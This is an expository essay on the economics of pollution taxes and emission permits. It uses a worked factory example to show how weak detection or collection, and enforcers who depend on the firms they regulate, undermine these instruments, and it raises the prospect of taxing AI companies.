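# Coercive enforcement as a precondition of pollution taxes and emission permits

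## How pollution taxes and permit markets work, and the enforcer they assume

A pollution tax charges a firm for every unit of pollution it releases. In a permit market, a public authority sets a limit on total pollution, issues permits adding up to that limit, and lets firms trade them. Economists have long favoured both over rules that specify which equipment each factory must install, and governments have applied versions of these policies to greenhouse gases, ozone-depleting chemicals and landfill waste.

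Pollution taxes and permit markets both need an enforcer to find out how much a firm emits, collect what it owes and compel it if it refuses. Economists mostly take this enforcer for granted, which is reasonable when a tax authority faces an ordinary manufacturer. It would be less reasonable if police forces, courts and tax offices came to run on systems supplied by the companies they had to tax. That possibility matters more now that legislators in the United States have begun to propose taxes on companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

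### Pigou's tax and one factory

Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it an externality. The classic example is factory smoke. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou described what it cost the residents of large towns: damaged buildings and vegetables, extra washing and cleaning, and extra artificial light. The factory owner paid for none of this. Pigou attributed the problem to the "technical difficulty of enforcing compensation", and held that the state could correct it with taxes on harmful activities and bounties for helpful ones. His remedy assumes that the state can make the owner pay when the neighbours cannot.

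A tax on each unit of pollution, set equal to the damage one more unit does to others, is called a Pigouvian tax. Masur and Posner, in *Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015), explain it with a factory that makes widgets and pollutes the air. Without a tax, the owner expands production until the last widget costs as much to make as it sells for, ignoring the neighbours' losses. A tax equal to those losses adds them to the owner's costs, so the owner produces less.

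Suppose, for example, that a factory emits 100 tonnes a year when it isn't charged for emissions. Its marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more tonne, is 100 − e dollars at e tonnes of emissions. The first cuts cost almost nothing, but the next cut costs about $30 at 70 tonnes and about $60 at 40 tonnes. If each tonne does $60 of harm and the government charges $60 a tonne, the owner cuts emissions as long as cutting is cheaper than paying, and stops at 40 tonnes, where 100 − e = 60.

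Cutting 60 tonnes costs the firm $1,800 (half of 60 × $60), and the tax on the remaining 40 tonnes is $2,400, for a total of $4,200. Cutting emissions only to 50 tonnes would cost $4,250 in total, as would cutting them to 30. The $1,800 spent on abatement spares the neighbours $3,600 of harm. The $2,400 of tax is a transfer to the government, not a further loss to society.

A pollution tax is appealing partly because the government needs less information to set it. Masur and Posner point out that a regulator who orders a particular reduction has to estimate both the harm and the firm's costs, whereas a regulator who sets a tax has to estimate only the harm. A tax also rewards the firm for inventing a cheaper way to cut pollution, which an order to install today's equipment rarely does. Masur and Posner consider the economist Ronald Coase's alternative, in which a factory's neighbours bargain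 with it. They answer that thousands or millions of people cannot coordinate to do so, and that a lawsuit would usually cost each of them more than their share of the damages.

### The permit version

Thomas Crocker proposed trading in pollution rights in 1966, and John Dales called for "markets in pollution rights" in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). An emission permit is a tradable right to emit one unit, and the total number issued is the cap. If the authority issues 40 one-tonne permits to the factory above and no others exist, the factory emits 40 tonnes. It would pay up to about $60 for one more permit, because the permit would save it that much.

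Trading matters once there is a second firm. Suppose a neighbouring factory has a marginal abatement cost of 80 − e, and each factory receives 30 permits. When each emits 30 tonnes, cutting one more tonne costs the original factory $70 and its neighbour $50, so the neighbour can cut further and sell its spare permits to the original factory. After ten permits have changed hands, the original factory emits 40 tonnes and its neighbour 20. Cutting one more tonne now costs each of them $60, so neither gains from further trade. Total emissions are still 60 tonnes, but the two firms together spend $100 less on abatement than they would without trading.

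In practice the $60 need not measure the harm. *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s, describes a two-step procedure in which public authorities fix a standard and then use a price to get firms to meet it. The price can come from a permit market like the one Dales suggested, or from a uniform tax, which Allen Kneese and Blair Bower proposed in 1968 and William Baumol and Wallace Oates developed in 1971. Baumol and Oates were also the first to show that such a tax is cost-effective, and David Montgomery formally analyzed permit markets in 1972.

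Taxes and permits have different effects when the authority misjudges the cost of cutting emissions. If cutting costs more than expected, a tax keeps the price at $60 and emissions rise, while a cap keeps emissions at 40 tonnes and the permit price rises. Masur and Posner prefer taxes in most settings partly for this reason, but they don't claim that taxes are always better.

### The acts that enforcement consists of

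A factory that complies with the tax spends $4,200 a year. A factory that emits its full 100 tonnes and ignores the bill spends nothing, unless someone enforces the tax. The table shows what enforcement involves and which bodies usually carry it out in the United States.

| Act | What it means at the factory | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Establishing that the factory emitted 40 tonnes and not 100 | The firm's own monitors and reports, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a state agency checks |
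| Assessing | Multiplying tonnes by $60, or comparing tonnes with permits held, and sending a bill or a notice of violation | The Internal Revenue Service, part of the Treasury, for a federal tax; the EPA or a state agency for permits and fines |
| Judging | Deciding who is right when the firm disputes the bill | Administrative tribunals and the courts |
| Collecting | Moving the money from the firm to the public purse, from its bank account if necessary | The Internal Revenue Service for taxes; the agency, or government lawyers suing on its behalf, for fines |
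| Using force | Seizing property, closing the site, removing people who stand in the way | Marshals and sheriffs acting on court orders, with police and ultimately soldiers behind them |

Officers seldom have to take the step in the bottom row, presumably because most firms expect that they would and pay long before then. But the steps depend on one another. A court judgment has little effect if nobody can seize an account, and a marshal has nothing to enforce if nobody measured the smoke. If any step is missing, the factory may no longer face the $60 set by statute, though that doesn't determine how far its emissions would rise.

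Permit markets need the same enforcement steps, plus a registry of who holds which permits. If anything, they are more vulnerable to weak enforcement. An uncollected tax is still a legal debt, but a permit has a price only because emitting without one costs more. The formal models treat permits as a kind of property and assume that the state protects them roughly as it protects other property.

### In what sense the enforcer is hidden

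The standard diagram of a tax leaves out all the acts in the table. Faivre and Cen (2026) draw a typical one in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, in which a tax shifts the supply curve, the quantity of the taxed activity falls, and a green area marks the revenue the government raises. The government raises that revenue only if the firm pays. The widget example has the same gap, because the statement that the factory "must pay" assumes everything in the table.

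Since the 1970s, economists have modeled firms that under-report their emissions or emit more than their permits cover, weighing the saving against the chance of a fine. These models usually take the inspector as given, with powers and a budget that the firm cannot influence, so they tend not to examine whether the enforcer is independent of the firm. A firm might supply the meters, hold the records, run the system that picks which returns to audit, or command the loyalty of the people who would have to carry out a seizure. The usual models vary the inspection rate and the size of the fine, which can both be high even when the enforcer depends on the firm in these ways.

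The assumption is easy to find in current work. Even Faivre and Cen, who are careful about much else, make it. They survey the harms that AI companies may cause other people, including higher electricity and water bills near data centres, lost jobs, cyberattacks and catastrophic accidents. They then review taxes that might address these harms, from levies on profits to charges on data-centre electricity or on tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes. They give three reasons to tax: to price the harm, to compensate the people who bear it, and to pay for oversight.

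Faivre and Cen also argue that an AI tax is practical, and they expect that a government could set one up faster than a new oversight programme. Other AI rules need audits and measurement techniques that hardly exist yet, and governments struggle to hire people who could carry them out. With taxes, firms already know how to file and pay, and governments already know how to assess, collect, audit and enforce. Independent public auditors are in place, and tax authorities hold records on many AI firms that they can check a new return against.

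This comparison between instruments seems right, at least for some tax bases. Utilities already meter the electricity and water that a data centre uses, so a tax on either needs little expertise in AI. A tax on AI-related use alone would need much more, since someone has to separate that use from everything else the servers do. But the argument is about tax systems in general. It is not based on a case in which an authority collected money from an AI company that was determined not to pay, and it assumes that the collector and the taxpayer are separate, as they are now.

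Faivre and Cen accept that a tax might slow investment and productivity growth, and that firms might move data centres, model training or reported profits to places with lower taxes. They warn that AI is hard to define and that firms restructure to avoid thresholds. Using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, so a uniform rate will misprice it. Customers or small companies may bear the cost, and large companies may treat the tax as permission to continue as before. They also say that enforcement depends on infrastructure, including tax audits, which can be costly and require expertise.

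Faivre and Cen also list political capture as a pitfall. AI firms have money and technical knowledge, while the workers and residents who would benefit from the revenue are scattered, so the firms are well placed to win narrow tax bases, exemptions and convenient reporting rules. They cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates. But the capture they describe happens while legislators are designing the tax. They do not list the risk that a tax office whose tools come from the firms it audits could fail to collect even a well-designed tax.

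### The complaint about benevolent rulers

Public choice economists, who treat politicians and officials as people pursuing their own interests, have accused Pigou's followers of a related mistake for more than sixty years. In *Politics, Policy, and the Pigovian Margins*, Buchanan (1962) argued that moving an activity from the market to political control reduces externalities only under highly restricted assumptions about how people behave in political systems.

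In a popular article for Econlib, *Why I am Skeptical of Market Failure Corrections* (2024), Jon Murphy, an economist at Nicholls State University, argues that Pigouvian taxes presume a benevolent dictator, while real governments are neither benevolent nor dictatorial. Officials want to keep their jobs, and committees trade one aim against another. Murphy cites the American tariff on Chinese electric cars as an example. In Murphy's account, the government called global warming urgent but shut out a product that would have reduced it, because the cars did not suit its voters. Murphy expects the same political pressures to distort a carbon tax.

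Readers replied under the article that the realistic alternative to an imperfect tax is usually a mix of mandates and subsidies that does worse, and rarely inaction. They added that declining to act is also a choice made by self-interested people. Murphy conceded that a distorted tax could be better than an actively harmful intervention, but still preferred no intervention at all. Neither side seems able to win this argument in general. Roy Ruffin's *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, had already argued that Pigouvian taxes might correct market failures, but that theory cannot settle the matter without a detailed look at the institutions involved.

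An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research finds it fair to accuse Pigou's followers of overlooking the failings of government, but not Pigou himself, who had pointed them out in 1912. In his later book, he again warned that public authorities are open to ignorance, pressure from sectional interests and corruption, so a market failure makes only an initial case for intervention. The same chapter quotes an American report on public utilities, which found that a city's agreement with a private company is "not self-enforcing" and that somebody must fight for it throughout its term. Pigou proposed specialist commissions whose members would hold long appointments and would not have to please voters. This would shield officials from electoral pressure but do less to protect those who cannot do their work without the company they regulate.

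The public-choice complaint overlaps with the enforcement condition but is distinct from it. Buchanan and Murphy doubt that a government will choose the right tax. Even if a government wants only the public good, correctly works out that the tax should be $60, and passes it into law, a factory may still decline to pay. A thoroughly selfish government may also be very good at collecting the tax. Murphy's point that no real government is a dictator comes closest to the enforcement condition, but it concerns votes and committees, not whether firms obey the law once it passes.

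Masur and Posner study government failure in practice, asking why American agencies almost never use Pigouvian taxes, which most economists recommend. As far as they could discover, neither the EPA nor any other federal agency had ever ordered one, and they found twenty references to Pigou or such taxes in the whole Congressional Record. Congress had passed a few measures that come close. The best example they found is a 1989 tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, with a rate proportional to the damage each chemical can do to the ozone layer.

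Their main explanation is that regulators believe they lack the legal power, and they argue that the regulators are mostly mistaken. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which polices dangerous workplaces, could set a standard so strict that compliance would leave almost no risk. It could then fine each violation according to the harm it was likely to cause, up to a limit of $7,000 when they wrote. Firms would treat the fine as a price. Enforcement fines would be the whole tax, so a firm that could safely ignore a citation would pay nothing.

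Masur and Posner then consider five obstacles. Harm is hard to value. Makers of pollution-control equipment lobby for rules that require their products, and established firms may like rules that keep newcomers out. Conservatives dislike the word "tax", and many liberals dislike selling permission to do harm. Lawyers and officials think of taxing as a job for Congress and of regulating as a job for agencies. An agency head has more to lose from a failed experiment than to gain from a successful one. They think none of these is a good enough reason for agencies not to tax pollution.

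A firm's refusal to pay is not among the five. The paper presents collection as a chore that would cost money but not be much of a hurdle. The workplace agency would have to bill every employer who creates a meaningful risk, not only those who break a rule, and it would need a quick way to hear objections. This view of collection was probably fair for a federal agency dealing with ordinary employers in 2015.

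## Economic models of firms that can evade a tax or a permit rule

The first economists to model firms that cheat on pollution rules borrowed their method from Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which an offender compares the gain from an offence with the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Applied to the factory with the $60 tax, this method predicts a worse outcome when penalties don't rise steeply than when they do.

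### Choosing what to emit and what to report

The firm makes two choices: how many tonnes to emit, e, and how many to report, r. It pays a tax of t on each tonne it reports. Inspectors visit at random and find its unreported tonnes with probability π. If they do, the firm pays a penalty F(e − r), which grows with the number of tonnes it hid and includes the tax it failed to pay. The firm minimises

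abatement cost + t·r + π·F(e − r).

Reporting one more tonne costs the firm t and lowers its expected penalty by π·F′(e − r), where F′ is the penalty on the last hidden tonne. If the firm reports some of its emissions but not all, these two amounts must be equal, since otherwise it would gain by reporting a little more or a little less:

t = π·F′(e − r).

Suppose instead that the firm cuts emissions by one tonne and leaves its report alone. It then hides one tonne fewer, which also saves it π·F′(e − r). It keeps cutting until the next cut would cost as much as it saves:

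marginal abatement cost = π·F′(e − r).

Together, the two equations imply that marginal abatement cost equals t, so a firm that lies on its return still cuts its emissions as far as an honest firm would. Harford (1978), in *Firm Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Pollution Standards and Taxes*, derived this result and found that scaling the expected penalty up or down leaves actual emissions unchanged. This is because a cheating firm has already hidden as many tonnes as is worth the risk. It would have to report any further tonne and pay tax on it, so cutting that tonne still saves it the tax.

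If a factory is caught cheating, suppose it owes the $60 tax on each hidden tonne, plus a surcharge in dollars equal to the square of the number of hidden tonnes. It then owes $700 if inspectors find 10 hidden tonnes and $2,700 if they find 30. If π is 0.5, the factory emits 40 tonnes and reports 10. It spends $1,800 on abatement, $600 on tax and $1,350 on expected penalties. The total is $3,750, which is $450 less than if it reported honestly. If π rises to 0.6, the factory reports 20 tonnes but still emits 40. In this example, cheating reduces government revenue but doesn't change emissions.

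Sandmo (2002), in *Efficient Environmental Policy with Imperfect Compliance*, shows that the result holds even when firms disagree about their chances of being caught, because each still compares its abatement cost with the same tax. A firm that dislikes risk reports more of its emissions than one that doesn't, but it emits the same amount.

A firm that can evade an emissions tax may respond as if the tax were higher or lower than its actual rate, t, depending on what makes detection more likely. Sandmo gives the example of dead fish floating ashore, which might bring inspectors to a plant whatever its tax return says. The firm then has an extra reason to cut emissions, as if the tax were higher than t. An unusually low return might also bring inspectors. In that case, emitting and reporting one more tonne makes the firm less likely to be inspected, as if the tax were lower than t. The two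 effects cancel if the chance of detection depends only on how many tonnes the firm hides.

A more important limit, noted by Harford (1987) in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, is that the result holds only as long as the firm doesn't evade the whole tax. In the example, the factory stops reporting altogether once π falls below about 0.43, and below that point weaker inspection means more pollution. At a π of 0.3, it emits about 51 tonnes. Macho-Stadler (2006), in *Environmental Regulation*, examines the full range of audit rates. She finds that when audits are rare, additional audits reduce emissions but the firm still reports the minimum, and that when audits are more frequent, additional audits improve the reports. She notes that most papers concentrate on the range with partial reporting. The range with no honest reporting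 seems more relevant to a government whose enforcement might fail badly.

### A flat fine and the effective price

Permit programmes usually charge the same fine for every tonne. Stranlund (2007), in *The regulatory choice of noncompliance in emissions trading programs*, knew of no such programme that punished violations at a rising rate. Let f be a constant fine per hidden tonne, again including any unpaid tax. Hiding a tonne costs the firm π·f on average and reporting it costs t, however many tonnes it has already hidden. The firm therefore reports everything if t is below π·f, and nothing if t is above it. In either case, one more tonne of pollution costs the firm the smaller of the two amounts:

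effective price = min(t, π·f).

The firm cuts emissions until its marginal abatement cost equals this effective price, which may be well below the official tax.

Suppose the tax is $60 per tonne and the fine is $100 per unreported tonne. If the probability of being fined, π, is 0.7, the expected fine is $70 per tonne, so the factory pays the tax and emits 40 tonnes. If π is 0.3, the expected fine is only $30 per tonne, so the factory reports nothing and emits 70 tonnes. Its abatement then costs $450 and its expected fines are $2,100, for a total of $2,550, compared with $4,200 if it paid the tax. The factory saves $1,350 on abatement, but its neighbours suffer $1,800 more harm than they would under an enforced tax.

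Legislators cannot fix this by raising the tax. At a π of 0.3, a tax of $120 has the same effect on emissions as a tax of $60, because the factory pays neither. They would do better to cut the tax to just under $30. The factory would then report all of its roughly 70 tonnes, and the government would collect about $2,100 without pursuing the factory for payment.

The table compares the flat fine with the rising penalty from the previous example. For a factory that hides 40 tonnes, both come to $4,000.

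| Chance of detection (π) | Flat fine: tonnes emitted | Flat fine: tonnes reported | Rising penalty: tonnes emitted | Rising penalty: tonnes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 0 | 78 | 0 |

A rising penalty holds emissions down at lower rates of inspection than a flat fine does, although at a π of 0.7 the factory hides about 13 tonnes that it would report under a flat fine. The rising penalty also gives some warning, since reports become less accurate before emissions rise. Under a flat fine, the factory switches from full honesty to none as soon as π drops below 0.6.

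### The same factory under a cap

A permit rule fits the same framework. Harford observes that a pollution tax is in effect a fine for exceeding a limit of zero, and that enforcing any limit requires a fine or something like it. Under a cap, the number of permits a firm holds replaces the tonnes it reports, and the permit price p replaces the tax. The important difference is that a legislature fixes t, while p depends on what firms will pay for a permit, which depends on what happens to firms without one.

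No firm will pay more for a permit than π·f, the expected fine for emitting a tonne without one. If the authority issues 40 permits to the factory, which here represents a market of similar firms, the cap would produce a permit price of $60 under full compliance. When π is 0.7, firms would pay up to $70, so the fine does not hold the price below $60. When π is 0.3, the price cannot exceed $30, and at that price the factory wants to emit 70 tonnes. It uses all 40 permits and emits another 30 tonnes without permits, so total emissions are the same as under the badly enforced tax.

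A government might choose such a ceiling on purpose. Sigman (2010), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Climate Policy*, explains that a moderate fine can act as a safety valve that lets firms avoid a spike in the permit price. Many programmes weaken this safety valve by making violators hand over the missing permits as well as pay the fine. Going without a permit then costs π·(f + p), which raises the ceiling in the example from $30 to about $43, and the factory emits 57 tonnes instead of 70.

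With the rising penalty, a tax and a cap no longer lead to the same emissions. At a π of 0.5, the factory emitted 40 tonnes under the tax, but it emits 55 tonnes under a cap of 40 with the same penalty schedule, and the permit price falls to $45. Malik (1990) explains the difference in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*. At any given permit price, a cheating firm emits exactly as much as an identical honest firm, provided that its chance of an audit is constant or depends only on the size of its violation. But the cheating firm buys fewer permits, which lowers the permit price and leads every firm in the market to emit more. Two earlier economists had applied Harford's tax result to permits and concluded that the frequency of monitoring would not affect pollution, but Malik points out that they had overlooked the change in the permit price. He also finds that when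 audits follow more complicated patterns, cheating can even raise the permit price, and trading no longer assigns the cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply.

Because firms share a permit price, lax enforcement against one affects the rest. The two factories hold 60 permits between them and, under full enforcement, trade them at $60. The original factory emits 40 tonnes and its neighbour, whose marginal abatement cost is 80 − e, emits 20. Suppose the fine is $100 and inspectors find 70 percent of the neighbour's uncovered tonnes but only 30 percent of the original factory's.

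The original factory will not pay more than $30 for a permit, and above that price the neighbour wants fewer than 50 of the 60 permits, so the price settles at $30. The neighbour then emits 50 tonnes, all covered by permits, and the original factory emits 70 tonnes while holding ten permits. Total emissions double from 60 tonnes to 120, even though the neighbour complies with the law. Under a $60 tax, the same lapse would leave the neighbour's emissions at 20 tonnes and the total at 90.

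The example is extreme because the badly inspected factory makes up half the market. Malik similarly warns that in a small market, one cheating firm can noticeably change how much the others emit. In a large market, the permit price might hardly move, and a firm whose expected fine was below that price would sell all its permits and emit more, as Stranlund describes. Macho-Stadler concludes that taxes do better than fixed limits or permits when firms can cheat. The tie in the single-factory example depends on a flat fine and on inspectors who treat every firm alike.

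### Where to send the inspectors

An agency with a limited budget has to decide which firms to inspect. When each firm has its own fixed limit, the best candidates are firms with old equipment and high abatement costs, because they have the most to gain from cheating. If both factories must stay at 30 tonnes, the first tonne over the limit saves the original factory $70 and its neighbour $50. With a fine of $100, the agency needs a detection probability of 0.7 to deter the original factory but only 0.5 to deter its neighbour.

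Stranlund and Dhanda (1999), in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, show that this reasoning fails once firms can trade permits. A firm that emits a tonne without a permit saves the permit price, which is the same for every firm. At a price of $60, a detection probability of 0.6 is enough to make both factories comply, and inspecting the original factory more closely would waste money.

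In these models, the size of a cheating firm's violation doesn't depend on its abatement costs. A plant that installs a cleaner process emits less, but it also sells the permits it no longer needs, so its emissions in excess of its permits stay the same. If audits cost the same everywhere and courts impose the same penalties, inspecting all firms at the same rate keeps total violations as low as the budget allows. The agency doesn't need to know any firm's abatement costs, which firms know much better than regulators do.

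The argument assumes random audits and a competitive permit market. Stranlund and Dhanda accept that uneven inspection makes sense if some plants cost more to audit or some courts are more lenient. They could not test their predictions on existing programmes because almost every firm complied, so they recommended laboratory experiments, which economists have since run. If one firm in a permit market cheats more than another, the theory suggests that the reason lies in how closely each is monitored and how severely each would be punished, not in their technology.

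### Tying the fine to the permit price

With a flat fine f and a detection probability π, firms comply as long as the permit price p is no higher than π·f. The agency may therefore have to inspect more often when permits become expensive. *Enforcing Transferable Emission Permit Systems*, a set of teaching notes based on this literature, recommends making the fine a multiple of the permit price. If the fine is three times the price, a detection probability of one third is enough to secure compliance at any price. Stranlund mentions that the EPA's Clear Skies proposal would have set the fine at three times the price in the latest permit auction.

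Stranlund adds that such a fine allows the authority to reach its emissions target without knowing firms' abatement costs. He also argues that, with a flat fine, an authority should aim for full compliance. Holding emissions to a given total takes the same amount of monitoring however many permits the authority issues, so issuing fewer permits and tolerating some violations saves nothing on monitoring and adds the cost of pursuing fines. Stranlund (2010) finds some exceptions in a later paper on taxes, *Should We Impose Emissions Taxes That Firms Evade?* Tolerating evasion can save on monitoring if, for example, managers dislike risk or courts are more likely to punish large violations.

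However, a fine tied to the permit price can fail if monitoring weakens. Suppose that the fine is three times the permit price and π slips from 0.34 to 0.3. The expected fine is now 90 percent of the permit price, whatever that price is, so every firm would rather cheat than buy permits. The permit price falls towards zero, the fine falls with it, and the factory emits 100 tonnes. A fixed fine of $100 would have kept its emissions at 70 tonnes. The authority could prevent the collapse by setting a minimum fine in dollars before monitoring fails.

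### Why a larger fine cannot replace inspection

In these models, only the product π·f matters to the firm. Becker argued that an agency could therefore save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily. Catching 1 percent of hidden tonnes and charging $7,000 for each creates the same expected fine of $70 per hidden tonne as catching 70 percent and charging $100, but requires far fewer inspectors.

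Sigman observes that governments rarely set very high fines. Such fines may seem unfair and meet political opposition, and they give violators a reason to spend heavily on lawyers. Permit programmes have mostly set modest fines, yet firms have complied more than the model predicts. Sigman calculates that, between 2005 and 2007, a firm in the European Union's carbon market needed to expect at least a 31 percent chance of detection for compliance to pay at the average permit price. She doubts that firms thought the risk was that high. They may have worried about their reputation, or about receiving fewer free permits in future. These informal penalties would make up for a low fine only if someone discovered the violation.

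A firm's ability to pay also limits how well fines deter it. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem, in which someone who already owes more than they own has little reason to avoid owing more. Suppose that the factory has $20,000 that a court could seize, and that the agency relies on a 1 percent chance of detection and a fine of $7,000 a tonne. If the factory hides 100 tonnes and is caught, it owes $700,000 but can pay only $20,000. Its expected loss is therefore $200, compared with $4,200 a year for honest compliance. It also has no reason to abate, since the fine exceeds its assets from the third hidden tonne onwards.

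Raising the fine to $70,000 a tonne would leave the expected loss at $200, because the factory would still have only $20,000 to lose. To make honesty the cheaper choice, the agency has to raise the detection probability π to at least 0.21, where π × $20,000 reaches $4,200. A larger fine would not lower this minimum, and the minimum is higher for a firm with fewer assets to seize.

A rich firm can also be judgment-proof if the authorities cannot reach its money. Stranlund's 2010 paper allows for part of this problem by separating the chance of an audit from the chance that a court imposes a penalty. A firm stays honest only if the tax is no higher than the fine multiplied by both probabilities. The same logic applies to the collection probability, s, which is the chance that an imposed fine is paid or seized. The effective price becomes min(t, π·s·f). With a π of 0.7 and a fine of $100, an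 s of 0.4 lowers the effective price from $60 to $28, and the factory emits 72 tonnes.

### An authority the firm cannot influence

In all these models, an authority sets π and F, and the firm responds. Stranlund's regulator commits at the outset to a detection probability that every firm knows. Malik lets the chance of an audit vary with a firm's emissions and permit holdings, but the authority decides the audit policy. Sandmo's firm can make an inspection less likely by emitting less or reporting more, but it has no power over the inspector. Sandmo and Macho-Stadler both assume that an inspection reveals the firm's true emissions.

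Sigman is more cautious about the government's control over π. She notes that whistle-blowers, often employees of the offending firm, expose a high share of the substantive environmental violations that come to light, and that environmental organisations find others. These sources can keep π above zero even when the official inspector does little. She does not model a firm's own efforts to reduce π.

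With the flat fine, a fall in π from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts the factory's expected cost from $4,200 a year to $2,550, so the factory would be willing to pay up to $1,650 a year to bring that fall about. In these models, however, it can choose only how much to emit and how much to report, or how many permits to hold.

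## Models of an enforcer that depends on the firms it regulates

In the standard models, a factory can lie about its emissions but cannot tamper with the authority that checks them. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) suggests a way to drop that restriction. A law sets out which moves it allows and the consequences of each. Hurwicz calls the wider set of moves people can actually make, legal and illegal, the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when the consequences in the true game make breaking the law less attractive than obeying it.

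Hurwicz argued that any conclusion about what a tax does depends on someone supplying information about who owes what, moving the money, and enforcing payment and disclosure. He thought economists had paid much less attention to these tasks than to the information that a good policy needs. He also rejected the claim that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy, enforces itself. That claim covers only legal moves, so a factory that cannot gain from any legal change may still gain by bribing the inspector.

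Besides filing a false return, a factory in the true game can bribe an official, move its money abroad, or become so useful to the government that officials hesitate to punish it. Some of these moves are legal, which makes them harder to rule out than bribery.

### Detection and collection

A firm that wants to weaken enforcement can try to lower either the detection probability, π, or the collection probability, s. Lawyers and economists have often conflated the two. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that writers had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing defendants who escape capture from those who cannot pay.

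Most of the literature on s concerns firms that are too poor to pay, which Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell (2005) shows that people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause engage in the harmful activity too often and take too little care. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) consider firms that file for bankruptcy immediately after a major spill or other accident. But s can also be low for a rich firm if the officials who should seize its money don't act.

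With the $60 tax, the $100 fine and a π of 0.7, a fall in s from 1 to 0.5 lowers the effective price, min(t, π·s·f), from $60 to $35 and raises the factory's emissions from 40 tonnes to 65. If better meters made detection perfect while s stayed at 0.5, the expected fine would rise only to $50, and the factory would still emit 50 tonnes. Raising the fine has no effect on a firm if nobody collects its fines.

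Suppose the factory can spend money to lower s. Each dollar off the effective price saves it a dollar on every tonne it still emits. It emits 40 tonnes at a price of $60 and 65 tonnes at $35, so each further weakening of the collector saves it more than the one before.

Suppose it costs the factory $35 a year to lower s by one percentage point. Lowering s from 1 to 0.5 would cost $1,750 and save about $1,310, so the factory wouldn't do it. Lowering s to zero would cost $3,500 and save the full $4,200 cost of honest compliance. A firm may therefore refuse to pay for somewhat weaker collection but pay to stop collection altogether. This result assumes that every point costs the same. If the last few honest officials are much harder to win over than the rest, the factory might lower s only partway or not at all.

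### Where the power to collect comes from

These formulas take s as given. Political scientists and sociologists have tried to explain why s is ever high, usually starting with force. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Max Weber defined the modern state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. He added that force is neither the normal nor the only means a state uses, and that other bodies may use it only to the extent that the state permits.

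On this definition, a government can hire private guards or buy its equipment from a company and remain a state, as long as it can still decide to use force against a particular taxpayer and have that decision carried out. A government might keep its monopoly on force against almost everyone but lack it against one firm.

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues that European rulers built their monopoly on force gradually, mostly as a by-product of war. To pay for fighting their rivals, they taxed the people under their control and protected merchants and bankers who could lend to them. Tilly compares this to a protection racket because rulers often charged for protection against dangers they had created themselves.

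For a long time these rulers depended on the people they were trying to control. A king could not fight a war without lords who brought their own armies and might join his enemies. Until the French Revolution, every European government relied on local magnates, who had some access to government-backed force and wide discretion in their own territories. Great capitalists lent money to the French crown and also collected its taxes under contract. Governments reduced this dependence only by placing their own officials in local communities and by creating police forces that answered to them rather than to individual patrons. Tilly describes both methods as effective but expensive.

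In the meantime, rulers bought the magnates' cooperation, partly by exempting them from taxes. A dependent enforcer would produce the same outcome under a pollution tax, applying the law to most firms but not collecting from those most useful to it. Tilly admits that the essay offers few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better read as a set of mechanisms than as proof that they operated everywhere.

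Tilly borrows the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's definition of legitimacy, under which an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities will probably act to confirm its decisions. This is close to a definition of s. A tax office needs several such confirmations. Suppose that an agency has to pursue a fine, a court has to uphold it, and a collector has to obtain the money. A firm can then escape the fine by influencing only one of the three. If each acts 95 percent of the time, s is about 0.86, and the expected fine is just enough to make the factory pay its tax. If each acts 90 percent of the time, s is about 0.73, and the factory emits 49 tonnes.

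*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why someone with a monopoly of force would protect taxpayers instead of robbing them. Its first example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but also defeated a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandit. Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything, so nobody bothers to produce. A "stationary bandit" who takes only part of what people earn, and stops others from stealing the rest, gives them a reason to work and collects more in the long run. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

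Olson and Tilly explain why a ruler would want to build a tax office. But a ruler who collects revenue from many people may gain by excusing one whose help he needs, so neither account implies that the office will treat every taxpayer alike.

Force alone would also be too expensive a way to collect taxes. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, describes a pyramid of measures, with persuasion and education at the bottom and coercion at the top. Taxpayers who consider the authority legitimate mostly comply in response to the measures at the bottom, knowing that coercion is possible. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. The law requires people to pay, but they do so out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. Their confidence depends on whether the government keeps its promises, acts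 fairly, and is willing and able to punish people who don't pay.

Levi distinguishes three groups. People who consider a government neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only if it coerces them. People who consider it trustworthy comply if they believe that it will make free-riders comply too. People who also consider it legitimate comply without coercion or assurance about others. An openly untaxed firm would therefore matter most for the second group. Ordinary taxpayers in that group would stop believing that the government makes free-riders comply, and the state would have to coerce people who used to pay without much prompting.

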